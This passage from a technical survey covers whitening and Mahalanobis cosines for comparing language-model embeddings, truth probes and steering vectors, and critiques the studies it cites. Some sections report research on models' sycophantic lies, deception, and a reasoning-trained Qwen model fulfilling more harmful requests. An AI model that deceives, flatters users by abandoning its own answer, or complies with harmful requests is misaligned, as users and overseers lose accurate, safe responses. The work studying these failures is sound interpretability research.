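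Capitalisation provides better evidence of meaning. The lowercase-to-uppercase direction ("always" to "Always") had noticeable whitened cosines with every language pair except French-to-Spanish. Park and colleagues point out that French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, whereas German capitalises all nouns. The pair "ami" and "Freund" therefore changes both language and capitalisation. Shared words are unlikely to explain the cosine, because an English list of capitalised words should share few tokens with a French-to-German list. The cosine seems to reflect a property that the two lists have in common, which also means that translation pairs don't always change only one concept.

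### Dictionaries of features

Whitening can also be tested by whether it helps an algorithm find meaningful groups of words, rather than by the angles between concepts. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions ("features") and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. Their version gives each general feature its own set of more specific ones, following the hierarchical theory. The team includes Park and Veitch, who helped develop the causal inner product.

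They trained it on the unembedding vectors of about 186,000 Gemma 2-2B tokens, after discarding rare and meaningless ones. With whitening, many features made sense. "Chicago" activated a feature for large cities such as Toronto and Atlanta, and "Queen" activated features for kings, for women and for words that begin with "qu". Without whitening, the researchers could see no coherent meaning in the features.

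Chance orthogonality can't explain why "Toronto" and "Atlanta" activate the same feature as "Chicago", so this result supports whitening more directly than a heatmap of near-zero cosines. But Muchane and colleagues judged the features by eye, from examples they did not pick at random, and reported no scores. They also didn't tune the training settings separately for the whitened and original vectors. Whitening changes the vectors' scale as well as the shape of their distribution, so a penalty or learning rate that works well on whitened vectors may work poorly on the originals. Centering the originals and rescaling them to the same average length as the whitened vectors would have been a useful control.

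The main experiments used hidden states from layer 20 and measured errors with ordinary Euclidean distance. These experiments also produced interpretable features, including one for marriage with more specific features for divorce and engagement. Whitening therefore isn't necessary for finding meaningful features in hidden states, whatever its value for unembedding vectors.

### Twenty-eight language pairs

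*When Language Representations Interact* repeated the heatmap analysis with all 28 pairings of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. After whitening, most pairings with no language in common were nearly orthogonal to each other. The paper notes that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so it focuses on the exceptions, which it finds align with known similarities between languages.

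This is a sounder approach than counting near-zero cosines, but shared words could affect the exceptions too. Of the 378 possible comparisons between pairings, 168 involve a common language, and the lists all come from the same three sets of analogies. Related languages also share spellings. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, and a model has one unembedding vector per token, so English-to-Spanish and German-to-Portuguese can share tokens despite having no language in common. More similar languages will share more tokens, so shared spelling could produce a pattern that looks like linguistic similarity. Removing identical tokens from the lists would test this.

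The study also reports that the four Germanic languages form a simplex, as do the four Romance languages. Given the experiments with nonsense categories, the shape alone is weak evidence of a language family. The distances between languages may be more informative, since the study finds that linguistically closer languages lie closer together. However, shared tokens would also shorten those distances.

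The study also cannot show how much whitening helped. It concludes that the causal inner product reduces overlap between language directions, but its heatmaps contain only whitened cosines. Even if they also included ordinary cosines, the study would need shuffled word lists to determine how much of any reduction was specific to languages.

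## Comparing probes and steering vectors taken from hidden states

Many claims about what a model represents rest on probes and steering vectors from its middle layers rather than on unembedding vectors. Researchers often compare both kinds with the plain cosine, but a probe turns a hidden state into a score, while a steering vector shifts the hidden state. A suitable cosine for probes uses the covariance matrix of the hidden states in its inner product, and one for steering vectors uses the inverse of that matrix.

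### Scores and displacements

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states h over some set of texts. A probe with weight vector w gives each hidden state the score wᵀh plus a constant. For two probes w and w′,

Cov(wᵀh, w′ᵀh) = wᵀΣw′

Dividing by the standard deviations of the two scores gives the Mahalanobis cosine of probes:

wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw · w′ᵀΣw′)

This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores.

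A displacement v is a steering vector or any other difference between hidden states. The product vᵀΣ⁻¹v measures the squared size of v relative to how much the hidden states vary in that direction. The whitened cosine compares two displacements on this scale, using the same formula with Σ⁻¹ in place of Σ.

The same two lists of numbers can be similar in one role and opposite in the other. Take (1, 3) and (1, −3) in a space where Σ is diag(100, 1):

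| Role of the vectors | Matrix | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | None | −0.80 |
| Probes | Σ | 0.83 |
| Displacements | Σ⁻¹ | −0.998 |

As probes, the two vectors give mostly the same readings, because both put the same weight on the first coordinate, which varies ten times as much as the second. As displacements, they are almost exact opposites when measured in standard deviations. Both shift the first coordinate by 1, which is only a tenth of a standard deviation, but they shift the second by 3 in opposite directions, which is three standard deviations each way.

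Both cosines survive an invertible change of coordinates. If every hidden state h becomes Ah, displacements become Av and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. A probe must become A⁻ᵀw to keep its scores. The matrices then cancel:

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀw′) = wᵀΣw′

(Av)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av′) = vᵀΣ⁻¹v′

The plain dot products become wᵀA⁻¹A⁻ᵀw′ and vᵀAᵀAv′, so plain cosines generally change. In the example, dividing the first coordinate of every hidden state by 10 turns the probes into (10, 3) and (10, −3), with a plain cosine of 0.83. It turns the displacements into (0.1, 3) and (0.1, −3), with a plain cosine of −0.998. This rescaling whitens the hidden states, so these cosines match the ones in the table.

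The product wᵀv needs no matrix. It is the change in the probe's score when v moves the hidden state.

Each probe w also has a matching displacement Σw, the covariance between the hidden state and the probe's score. The whitened cosine between two probes equals the Mahalanobis cosine between their matching displacements. The relation λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ links the two spaces at the output in a similar way.

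Both cosines depend on the texts through Σ, so the same two probes can agree on film reviews and disagree on legal documents. For random weight vectors, the chance level is about 1/√k, as it was for differences between random words, but k is computed from Σ, so it also depends on the texts.

### Whitening and the accuracy of a probe

Whitening changes the cosine between two probes but need not change their predictions. If z = W(h − μ) is the whitened hidden state, the probe w on h gives the same scores as the probe W⁻ᵀw on z, apart from a constant. A probe trained only to minimise prediction error will therefore make the same predictions in both spaces, provided the best solution is unique.

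Regularization breaks this equivalence. Researchers often add a penalty c‖w‖² to discourage large weights. After whitening, the same scoring rule has the penalty

c‖W⁻ᵀw‖² = c wᵀΣw

After whitening, an L2 penalty on a linear probe's weights penalizes the variance of the probe's scores instead of the length of the original weight vector. To produce scores with a standard deviation of 1 from a single direction with variance s, a probe on the original hidden states needs a weight of 1/√s. If the penalty coefficient is c, the penalty is c/s before whitening and c afterwards. For directions with variances of 100 and 0.01, the original penalties are 0.01c and 100c, so the probe will avoid the low-variance direction unless it is very informative. Whitening removes this preference, which helps if the low-variance directions encode the property being probed and hurts if they contain mostly noise.

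Leaving out the penalty doesn't always restore the equivalence. With fewer training examples than dimensions, many probes can fit the examples perfectly, and the one training produces may depend on the coordinates. Stopping training early can also make the result depend on the coordinates.

Difference-of-means probes use the difference δ between the average hidden states of two classes as a weight vector, although δ is a displacement. Whitening turns δ into Wδ, and a probe with those weights gives the same scores as a probe with weights WᵀWδ = Σ⁻¹δ on the original hidden states. This is the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, which accounts for covariance and can be much more accurate than δ.

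### Truth probes in different domains

Researchers disagree about whether language models have one general representation of truth or several specific ones. The evidence for several includes probes that fail outside their training domain and small cosines between probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well the angles between truth probes predict transfer between domains.

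Five of their datasets contained definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Others contained sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and several kinds of deception. They averaged each response's hidden states at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B and trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset. They measured transfer by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a useless probe.

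Probes for the five basic kinds of truth transferred well to one another but almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets worked on each one, so a general direction existed even though most single-domain probes did not recover it.

Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC with R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine used the covariance of data from the probe's test domain. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, including some with excellent transfer. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements, while the sycophancy probe scored only 0.60 on definitional ones.

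Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the failure of the plain cosine to low-variance directions. Their hidden states have 8,192 coordinates but fewer than 200 effective dimensions. Weights along the remaining directions hardly affect the scores, so training barely constrains them, yet they count fully in the plain cosine. The team also used a weak regularization penalty, which leaves these weights freer to vary.

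The correction therefore changes a conclusion about what the model represents. Two truth probes with a near-zero plain cosine may still give almost the same scores, so the cosine is not evidence that the model represents two kinds of truth separately.

Simulations supported the result. Across five artificial data distributions, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain cosine.

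The choice of regularization can affect claims about geometry. Among Llama models, sycophancy probes were less aligned with other truth probes in chat models than in base models. In two Qwen models, the same difference appeared only when the regularization penalty was 10,000 times stronger.

### Why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to 24 datasets and derived the relationship mathematically. Their results give the R² of a straight-line fit to AUROC for three versions of the cosine:

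| Model and datasets | Full Σ | No matrix | Diagonal of Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

The last column is equivalent to standardizing the hidden states before comparing probes. Standardization worked best in Timkey and van Schijndel's test of word similarity, but here it was usually no better than doing nothing. Evidently the covariances between coordinates matter for these probes, as well as the few coordinates with large variances.

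The derivation assumes two equally common classes whose scores are normally distributed within each class. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ_in the average covariance within the classes. A probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target task is

s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣ_in w)

and its AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best possible probe is Fisher's discriminant, w* = Σ_in⁻¹δ. Call its signal-to-noise ratio z.

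The total covariance is Σ = Σ_in + ¼δδᵀ, because the gap between the class means adds variance along δ. Multiplying by w* gives

Σw* = (1 + z²/4) δ

so wᵀΣw* is proportional to wᵀδ, the separation that w achieves between the classes. Rearranged, the formula for the Mahalanobis cosine between w and w* becomes

[s / √(4 + s²)] / [z / √(4 + z²)]

The numerator is the correlation between the candidate probe's score and the true label, and the denominator is the same correlation for the best probe. If the best probe is nearly perfect, the denominator is close to 1, and the Mahalanobis cosine nearly equals the candidate's correlation with the label. Both this correlation and AUROC measure how well the candidate separates the classes, so the cosine should predict AUROC.

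AUROC rises almost linearly with the correlation because both level off as s grows. When s is 1, the correlation is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. When s is 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92. A straight line with slope 1/√π (about 0.56) and an AUROC of 0.5 at zero correlation would give AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.90.

The method has limited practical use because training the reference probe requires labeled data from the target task, and anyone with those labels can measure the candidate's AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for explaining why two probes behave alike than for predicting performance on a task without labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that future work could use an unsupervised method to find the reference direction.

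The fit also weakens when the reference is not close to Fisher's discriminant. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79 with difference-of-means probes. For a reference δ, wᵀΣδ is no longer proportional to wᵀδ, so the cosine no longer tracks the separation between the classes. Using Σ_in instead of Σ lowered R² to 0.83, because the cosine then becomes s/z, which doesn't level off as AUROC does.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report z above 20 for every dataset and conclude from this that the line has almost the same slope for every task. This part of the theory's fit to real models is less secure. A z of 20 implies an AUROC within 10⁻⁴⁰ of 1, while an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a z of only 3.3. They computed z on the data used for fitting, with at most about 2,000 examples in spaces of 3,584 to 8,192 dimensions, so overfitting probably inflated it. With a z of 3.3, the denominator would be 0.86 instead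 of 1, and slopes could differ noticeably between tasks. This doesn't affect the measured R² values, which use AUROC on separate data.

### Unembedding statistics applied to hidden states

Acharya and colleagues combined hidden states with a different matrix, the one they had computed from unembedding vectors. They wanted to know whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept from one language to another within the same model. Their method had three steps:

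1. Multiply the concept vector by the inverse square root of the source language's matrix.
2. Apply the rotation that best aligns the two languages' whitened vectors.
3. Multiply by the square root of the target language's matrix.

They used the plain cosine to compare the result with the concept vector measured in the target language. The baseline used a rotation without whitening.

They also ran a matched-spectrum control, which keeps the variances of the real matrix but replaces its principal directions with random ones. Over 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrix beat the baseline in 50.3% of cases, and the randomized matrix did so in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference). The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, respectively.

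Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions, regardless of what those directions represent. But both versions won only about half the time, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. Their ridge term of 0.1 may have contributed to this weak result. If the variances of the unembedding vectors were much smaller than 0.1, the ridge would dominate both matrices, and both methods would nearly match the baseline.

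The experiment also doesn't test the causal inner product. This objection follows from the coordinate rule for the output layer and is separate from Acharya and colleagues' own analysis. Their concept vectors are displacements, computed as average differences between final hidden states. When the statistics come from unembedding vectors, the inner product for displacements uses Cov(γ), so the matching map is Cov(γ)^(1/2). Acharya and colleagues applied the inverse square root, which suits differences between unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues' theory also gives a concept the same direction in every language, so it doesn't predict that a rotation between languages would help. Neither the null result nor a positive one would therefore be evidence for or against the causal inner product.

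### Concepts in low-variance directions

The failed transfer test led Acharya and colleagues to the spectral scores described earlier, which are negative for vectors that lie more in low-variance directions of the unembedding matrix. Activation differences had negative scores in all 17 models, but random directions also score below zero because they weight every principal direction equally. The concept vectors leaned further towards low variance than random directions did in only 13 models.

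Differences between the unembedding vectors of paired words showed the reverse. In the four models with a random control, concept pairs scored between +0.05 and +0.10, while random word pairs scored between −0.07 and −0.12.

As noted earlier, λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ predicts a contrast of this kind at the last layer. A calculation independent of Acharya and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose that the logarithms of the variances sᵢ are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a vector's squared length along each principal direction is proportional to sᵢᵃ for some number a. The score is then

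Φ((a − 1)σ / √2) − ½

Multiplying a vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ divides each component by sᵢ, which lowers a by 2. The spread σ follows from the share of variance in the top tenth of the directions, and a from the score of the word-pair differences:

| Model | Word-pair differences | Predicted for λ̄ | Measured for activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.07 | −0.4 | −0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.05 | −0.3 | −0.36 |
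| SmolLM2-1.7B | +0.06 | −0.3 | −0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.10 | −0.3 | −0.14 |

The formula predicts the correct sign and roughly the correct typical size, but not the differences between models. Some of the agreement may also be coincidence, because the measured vectors aren't proper estimates of λ̄. Adding λ̄ for gender to a context should make "queen" more likely as the next word. Acharya and colleagues instead compared the hidden states after the model had read "queen" or "king" alone, and the model uses those states to predict what comes after that word.

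The formula applies only to the final layer, but the earlier layers may not need a special explanation either. The average score was −0.009 for the input embeddings, −0.171 after the first layer, −0.295 halfway through the model and −0.277 at the end. Random directions score between −0.16 and −0.21 in the Qwen models. The score after the first layer is within that range, so the initial drop could mean that the vectors have lost their alignment with the unembedding matrix, without the active move towards low variance that Acharya and colleagues propose.

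Acharya and colleagues also found negative scores with two other methods. Features from sparse autoencoders scored −0.24 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B. The approximation above gives about −0.27 and −0.18 for random directions in those models, so these features don't clearly favour low variance. The probe scores discussed earlier were also within the range for random directions.

The steering results were mixed. Acharya and colleagues split each concept vector into its parts along the top and bottom tenths of the principal directions, added each part to the hidden states at four layers, and measured the rise in perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. They tested six steering strengths in each of five models. In 17 of the 30 combinations, at least one part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, and they excluded these combinations because the model had broken down.

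In seven of the remaining 13 cases, the high-variance part did significantly more damage, and the low-variance part never did. The seven cases came from four models, and Mistral-7B showed no significant difference. At the strongest usable setting, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% in Gemma-2-2B and 383% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.8% and 223% for the low-variance part. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 1,000% cutoff after seeing the results and did not correct for running 30 tests.

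We should expect some difference even if high-variance directions have no special function. At the output, a displacement δ changes the logits by amounts whose variance across the vocabulary is δᵀCov(γ)δ. In Gemma-2-2B, the top tenth of the directions holds 39.8% of the variance and the bottom tenth 1.6%, so random displacements of equal length would change the logits about five times as much in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth. The experiment added the vectors at earlier layers, so later layers could have changed this ratio. It also does not establish whether the gentler, low-variance part steers the concept as well as the full vector.

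Acharya and colleagues suggest that the high-variance directions carry grammar, but the evidence is weak. In six of eight models, probes for parts of speech were more accurate on the tenth of directions with the most variance than on the tenth with the least, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Both Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse, and so did both models tested on Chinese. Probes that used all the directions reached 78% to 86%, while probes limited to either tenth stayed below 65%, so neither tenth holds most of the grammatical information.

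### Plain cosines between steering vectors

Recent studies still often use plain cosine similarity to compare steering vectors. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for concepts such as happy versus sad from text and from images, in three models that generate both. They then tested whether a vector from one medium could steer generation in the other. The cosine similarity between the text and image vectors correlated only moderately with successful transfer (Spearman's ρ = 0.38).

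In one of the models, Emu3.5, the cosines were close to zero for every concept except color, yet vectors from text steered images slightly better on average than vectors from images did. (The image vectors were weak in that model, which made them easy to match.)

Two random hidden states from the same medium had a cosine of about 0.75 in the middle layers of another model, UniAR, so Zeng and colleagues centered the hidden states before comparing them. Centering does not change the steering vectors, because they are differences between hidden states. Zeng and colleagues judged the steering cosines against a chance level of ±0.03, about what uniformly random directions in 4,000 dimensions would give. The chance level would be higher for differences between hidden states that vary more in some directions than in others.

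A whitened cosine would account for the variances, but text and image states occupy separate regions in these models and probably have different covariances. For a text vector that steers images, the covariance of the image states seems the better choice because the vector moves those states.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that different types of training prompt gave steering vectors with distinct directions but similar performance in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Whether the directions count as distinct could depend on the metric. The whitened cosine will make the vectors look more alike if they differ mainly in directions where hidden states vary a lot, and less alike if they differ mainly in low-variance directions.

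No cosine based on Σ directly measures how steering changes the output. For small displacements, the matrix JᵀCov[γ | λ]J that Picozzi tested measures the effect on next-token predictions, and its results also stay the same under a change of coordinates. A researcher therefore has to choose whether to compare steering vectors by their size relative to natural variation or by their effects.

A probe's weight vector w can also be a poor steering vector, because the displacement that matches the probe is Σw, not w. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues used probe weights as truth directions and added them to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Most domain-specific directions improved the model's preference for correct answers, by 0.05 in log-odds on average, while a domain-general direction worsened it by 0.07. They suggest that the model may not use the general direction when it answers, but the direction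 may have failed because they added w instead of Σw.

### A covariance matrix from 600 hidden states

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a whitened cosine in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They studied why training on harmless reasoning examples made two Qwen2.5 models more likely to fulfil harmful requests. At each layer, they computed a safety direction, the average difference between hidden states after a refusal and after compliance, and a reasoning direction, the average difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect solutions. Both directions are displacements, so Σ⁻¹ is the right kind of matrix for comparing them.

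The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model. It averaged about −0.13 in the layers that Zhu and colleagues first selected for their remedy, and reached −0.75 near the end of the 7B model. They conclude that improving reasoning pushes hidden states away from safe behaviour.

However, Zhu and colleagues estimated each covariance matrix from only 600 hidden states, while the models have 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions. After centering, 600 vectors can vary in at most 599 directions. At least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger one therefore have an estimated variance of zero, so the matrices have no inverse. They made the matrices invertible by adding a ridge term of 0.001 to every variance.

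The ridge term then sets the metric in all the unsampled directions. Let p⊥ and q⊥ be the parts of two displacements that lie in those directions. The whitened product is

[sum over sampled directions i of (uᵢᵀp)(uᵢᵀq) / (sᵢ + 0.001)] + 1,000 p⊥ᵀq⊥

If the sampled directions have a variance of about 1, an unsampled component counts about 1,000 times as much as a sampled one in the product. A displacement with 1% of its squared length outside the sampled directions would then have 91% of its whitened squared length there. The reported cosines could therefore mostly reflect plain cosines between the unsampled parts.

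Zhu and colleagues report that the condition number stays below 400,000 and take this as a sign of numerical stability. A computer can invert such a matrix accurately, but 600 hidden states may still be too few to estimate it. Repeating the calculation with several ridge terms, or with many more hidden states, would show whether the cosines are stable. The Mahalanobis cosine of probes is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't require inverting Σ, only enough examples to estimate the correlation between two sets of scores.

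The negative cosines are too consistent across layers to be due to chance alone, but they may come from differences in style or in the final token, which could contribute to both directions. The correct solutions mostly came from reference answers, the model wrote the incorrect ones, and the refusals all used one fixed template.

A negative whitened cosine also doesn't imply that moving along the reasoning direction lowers the plain projection onto the safety direction, which Zhu and colleagues used to measure the effect of training. For example, with Σ = diag(100, 1), the displacements (1, 1) and (1, −0.5) have a plain dot product of 0.5 but a whitened dot product of −0.49. In the 3B model, the measured shifts along the safety direction had different signs in different layers and averaged close to zero.

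The proposed remedy adds a training penalty on the squared plain projection of each shift onto the safety direction, so it doesn't depend on the whitened cosine. The share of harmful requests the models fulfilled fell from 20.3% to 10.0% at 3B and from 25.3% to 11.3% at 7B, close to the levels before reasoning training.

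## Effects of whitening on similarity, retrieval, classification and bias tests

Whitening gives any set of vectors equal variance in every direction, but this doesn't always make their cosines more useful. In benchmarks, it often improves comparisons between hidden states from ordinary language models. It tends to hurt models already trained to make cosines reflect meaning, and it usually lowers classifier accuracy.

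### Sentence similarity

In 2021, two studies applied whitening to sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence with one vector. In one, Su and colleagues used it to correct anisotropy in pretrained language models, according to *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023). The other, *WhiteningBERT* (2021), cites whitening's earlier successes in image retrieval and in mapping word vectors between languages. Su and colleagues' method can also shorten the vectors by keeping only the first columns of the whitening matrix. Shortening them saves storage and speeds up search, as *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) explains. It also drops the weakest directions, which full whitening would amplify the most.

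Ono and colleagues whitened the vectors of seven models with statistics from Wikipedia text. They then measured the rank correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings, using WordSim-353 for pairs of words and STS-B for pairs of sentences:

| Model | Average cosine | After whitening | WordSim-353 | After whitening | STS-B | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.263 | 0.620 | 0.428 | 0.596 |
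| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.446 | 0.559 | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.560 | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.578 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.536 | 0.532 | 0.845 | 0.811 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.001 | 0.718 | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.477 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.686 | 0.661 | 0.707 | 0.684 |

The average cosine fell to nearly zero in every model, but the score on STS-B, a sentence similarity benchmark, rose only for GPT-2 and GloVe. BERT's average cosine dropped from 0.821 to 0.002, and its STS-B score also fell.

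Whitening lowered the STS-B scores of the two SimCSE models by 0.03 to 0.05, though they still scored well above all the other models. SimCSE uses contrastive training, which directly optimises cosines to be high for matching sentences and low for others. The relative variance of the embeddings along different directions is therefore part of what the model has learned, and whitening discards it. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* instead builds whitening into the training, so the encoder can adapt to it.

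Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found a similar split. Whitening improved sentence similarity for BERT and LaMA but generally not for models fine-tuned to produce embeddings, and it hurt an OpenAI embedding model. Their BERT result contradicts that of Ono and colleagues, possibly because the two studies computed the whitening statistics from different text. The algorithm Forooghi and colleagues describe uses the same embeddings it transforms, while Ono and colleagues used Wikipedia for every test. Word weighting also matters. In the comparison by Yokoi and colleagues, whitening lowered BERT's STS-B score when words were weighted equally and raised it when they were weighted by frequency.

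### Alternatives to the cosine

Another option is to keep the vectors and change the similarity measure. Parupudi compared 19 measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets: three with graded similarity ratings, two for detecting paraphrases, and two that label whether one sentence follows from another. In the nine encoders whose largest coordinate held over 1% of the variance, the best alternative beat cosine similarity by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation. In the other ten, the average gain was only 0.001.

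The best-performing measures compared coordinates by rank or added up absolute differences. If two vectors differ by 10 in one coordinate and by 0.1 in each of 767 others, that one coordinate accounts for 93% of the squared distance but only 12% of the sum of absolute differences. A rank measure uses only the order of the coordinates, so making the largest one even larger does not change the result. Several other measures are effectively the same as cosine similarity. For example, the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, so it ranks pairs from most to least similar in the same order.

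Parupudi ruled out model size and vector length as explanations. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 from the best alternative, but SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a contrastively trained model of the same size, gained only 0.004. Scaling every vector to length 1 hardly changed the gains.

Separating the geometry from the training that produced it is harder. Parupudi points to two exceptions. E5-Mistral-7B had contrastive training but gained from other measures, while multilingual BERT had none and did not gain. E5-Mistral-7B is the better evidence. Multilingual BERT counts as evenly spread because its largest coordinate holds 0.5% of the variance, but its IsoScore of 0.068 is almost the same as that of ordinary BERT (0.064), which is not counted as evenly spread.

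The gain correlated less strongly with the average cosine (linear correlation 0.69) than with the largest coordinate's share of the variance (0.95).

Changing the similarity measure only partly makes up for an unsuitable encoder. On STS-B, the best alternative to cosine similarity raised the average score of the nine affected encoders from 0.479 to 0.566, while the other ten averaged 0.857 with plain cosine. Removing the top ten principal directions helped all nine affected encoders but lowered the average score of the other ten by 0.014, because the strongest directions in those ten carry useful information.

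### Results that whitening guarantees

An average cosine near zero says little about the quality of whitened vectors because the procedure forces it. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* lists identities that hold whenever researchers compute the whitening map from the same N vectors that they evaluate. The whitened vectors z₁, …, z_N add up to zero, and their average squared length is the dimension d. Expanding the square of their sum gives the average dot product between two different vectors:

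average of zᵢᵀzⱼ over i ≠ j = −d / (N − 1)

For 100,000 whitened vectors in 768 dimensions, the average dot product between two different vectors is about −0.008, while the average squared length is 768. The average cosine will therefore be almost exactly zero, whether the vectors encode meaningful sentences or random numbers.

The spread of the cosines isn't informative either. After whitening, the cosines in the five transformers tested by Ono and colleagues had standard deviations of 0.041 to 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions in 768 dimensions. The whitened vectors may still be meaningful, but only a test of which pairs have the higher cosines can show whether they are.

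*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* found a case where one of these identities passed for evidence. Betser and colleagues (2025) had compared the lengths of whitened CLIP image embeddings with the lengths expected under a normal distribution. The measured standard deviation was 3.94 and the supposed theoretical value 3.96. But the theoretical value came from the formula

standard deviation of length = √(d − (mean length)²)

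with the measured mean length inserted. This holds for any distribution after whitening on the same sample. The correct value for a normal distribution in 768 dimensions is 0.71, so the embeddings actually deviated from it by a factor of more than five.

Fitting and testing a whitening map on the same vectors can also hide real structure. When the researchers fitted the map on half of the image embeddings and tested it on the other half, the length of a whitened vector correlated at −0.45 with its alignment to the strongest direction. When they used the same sample for both steps, the correlation nearly vanished. To avoid this, they split the data and also run the same analysis on artificial normal data with the same mean and covariance.

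Whitening affects cosine similarity most when there are no more vectors than dimensions. If N vectors span N − 1 dimensions after centering, whitening within those dimensions gives every pair the same cosine, −1/(N − 1). The vectors then form a regular simplex, and their cosines contain no information about which sentences are alike.

### Classification

Forooghi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on sentence embeddings from eight models, using seven datasets. Whitening lowered average accuracy for every model. The four models based on BERT, with 768 dimensions, lost 2.5 to 4.1 points. OpenAI's embedding model, with 1,536 dimensions, lost 7.2 points, and the three LLaMA-based models, with 4,096, lost 13.9 to 15.2. (Forooghi and colleagues report a decline on every dataset without exception, but their table contains one small gain, from 82.66% to 82.80%.)

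A shortage of data probably caused part of the damage. The results for LLaMA show much larger losses on two of the smaller datasets:

| Dataset | Samples | Accuracy before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10,664 | 87.08% | 75.90% |
| MPQA | 10,608 | 88.60% | 78.15% |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | 96.55% | 86.67% |
| SST-F | 8,544 | 46.34% | 34.73% |
| TREC | 5,956 | 90.27% | 60.82% |
| CR | 3,777 | 90.36% | 60.80% |
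| MRPC | 1,513 | 71.95% | 66.81% |

CR has fewer samples than LLaMA has dimensions. If Forooghi and colleagues fitted the map on each dataset's own embeddings, as their algorithm indicates, whitening would have made all the CR vectors almost equally far apart. A classifier could then learn little from one sentence about another. This effect can't have been complete in every model, because a fine-tuned LLaMA still reached 72% on CR. MRPC doesn't fit the pattern, but all eight models ended between 65% and 69% on it, which suggests that scores there had little room to fall.

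Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, avoided this shortage by estimating the mean and covariance from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. They tested five embedding models on hundreds of tasks from MMTEB, a multilingual benchmark that includes classification, retrieval and other uses of embeddings. The scores changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Length of mean vector | Mean direction removed | Full whitening |
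|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

Whitening still hurt every model, though much less than it hurt LLaMA in the other study. Removing a random direction changed the scores by at most 0.03 points. Since these embeddings have length 1, the squared length of the mean vector equals the average cosine between independent pairs. This average is about 0.72 for the first model, which improved when its mean direction was removed but got worse with whitening, by more than any other model. A model with a high average cosine may therefore do better with a small correction, such as removing the mean direction, than with full whitening.

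In a larger test of 38 models, removing the mean direction clearly improved classification in 29 and clearly harmed it in none. Ren and colleagues say they added models with long mean vectors after early results suggested that such models benefit most, so the typical embedding model may benefit less often.

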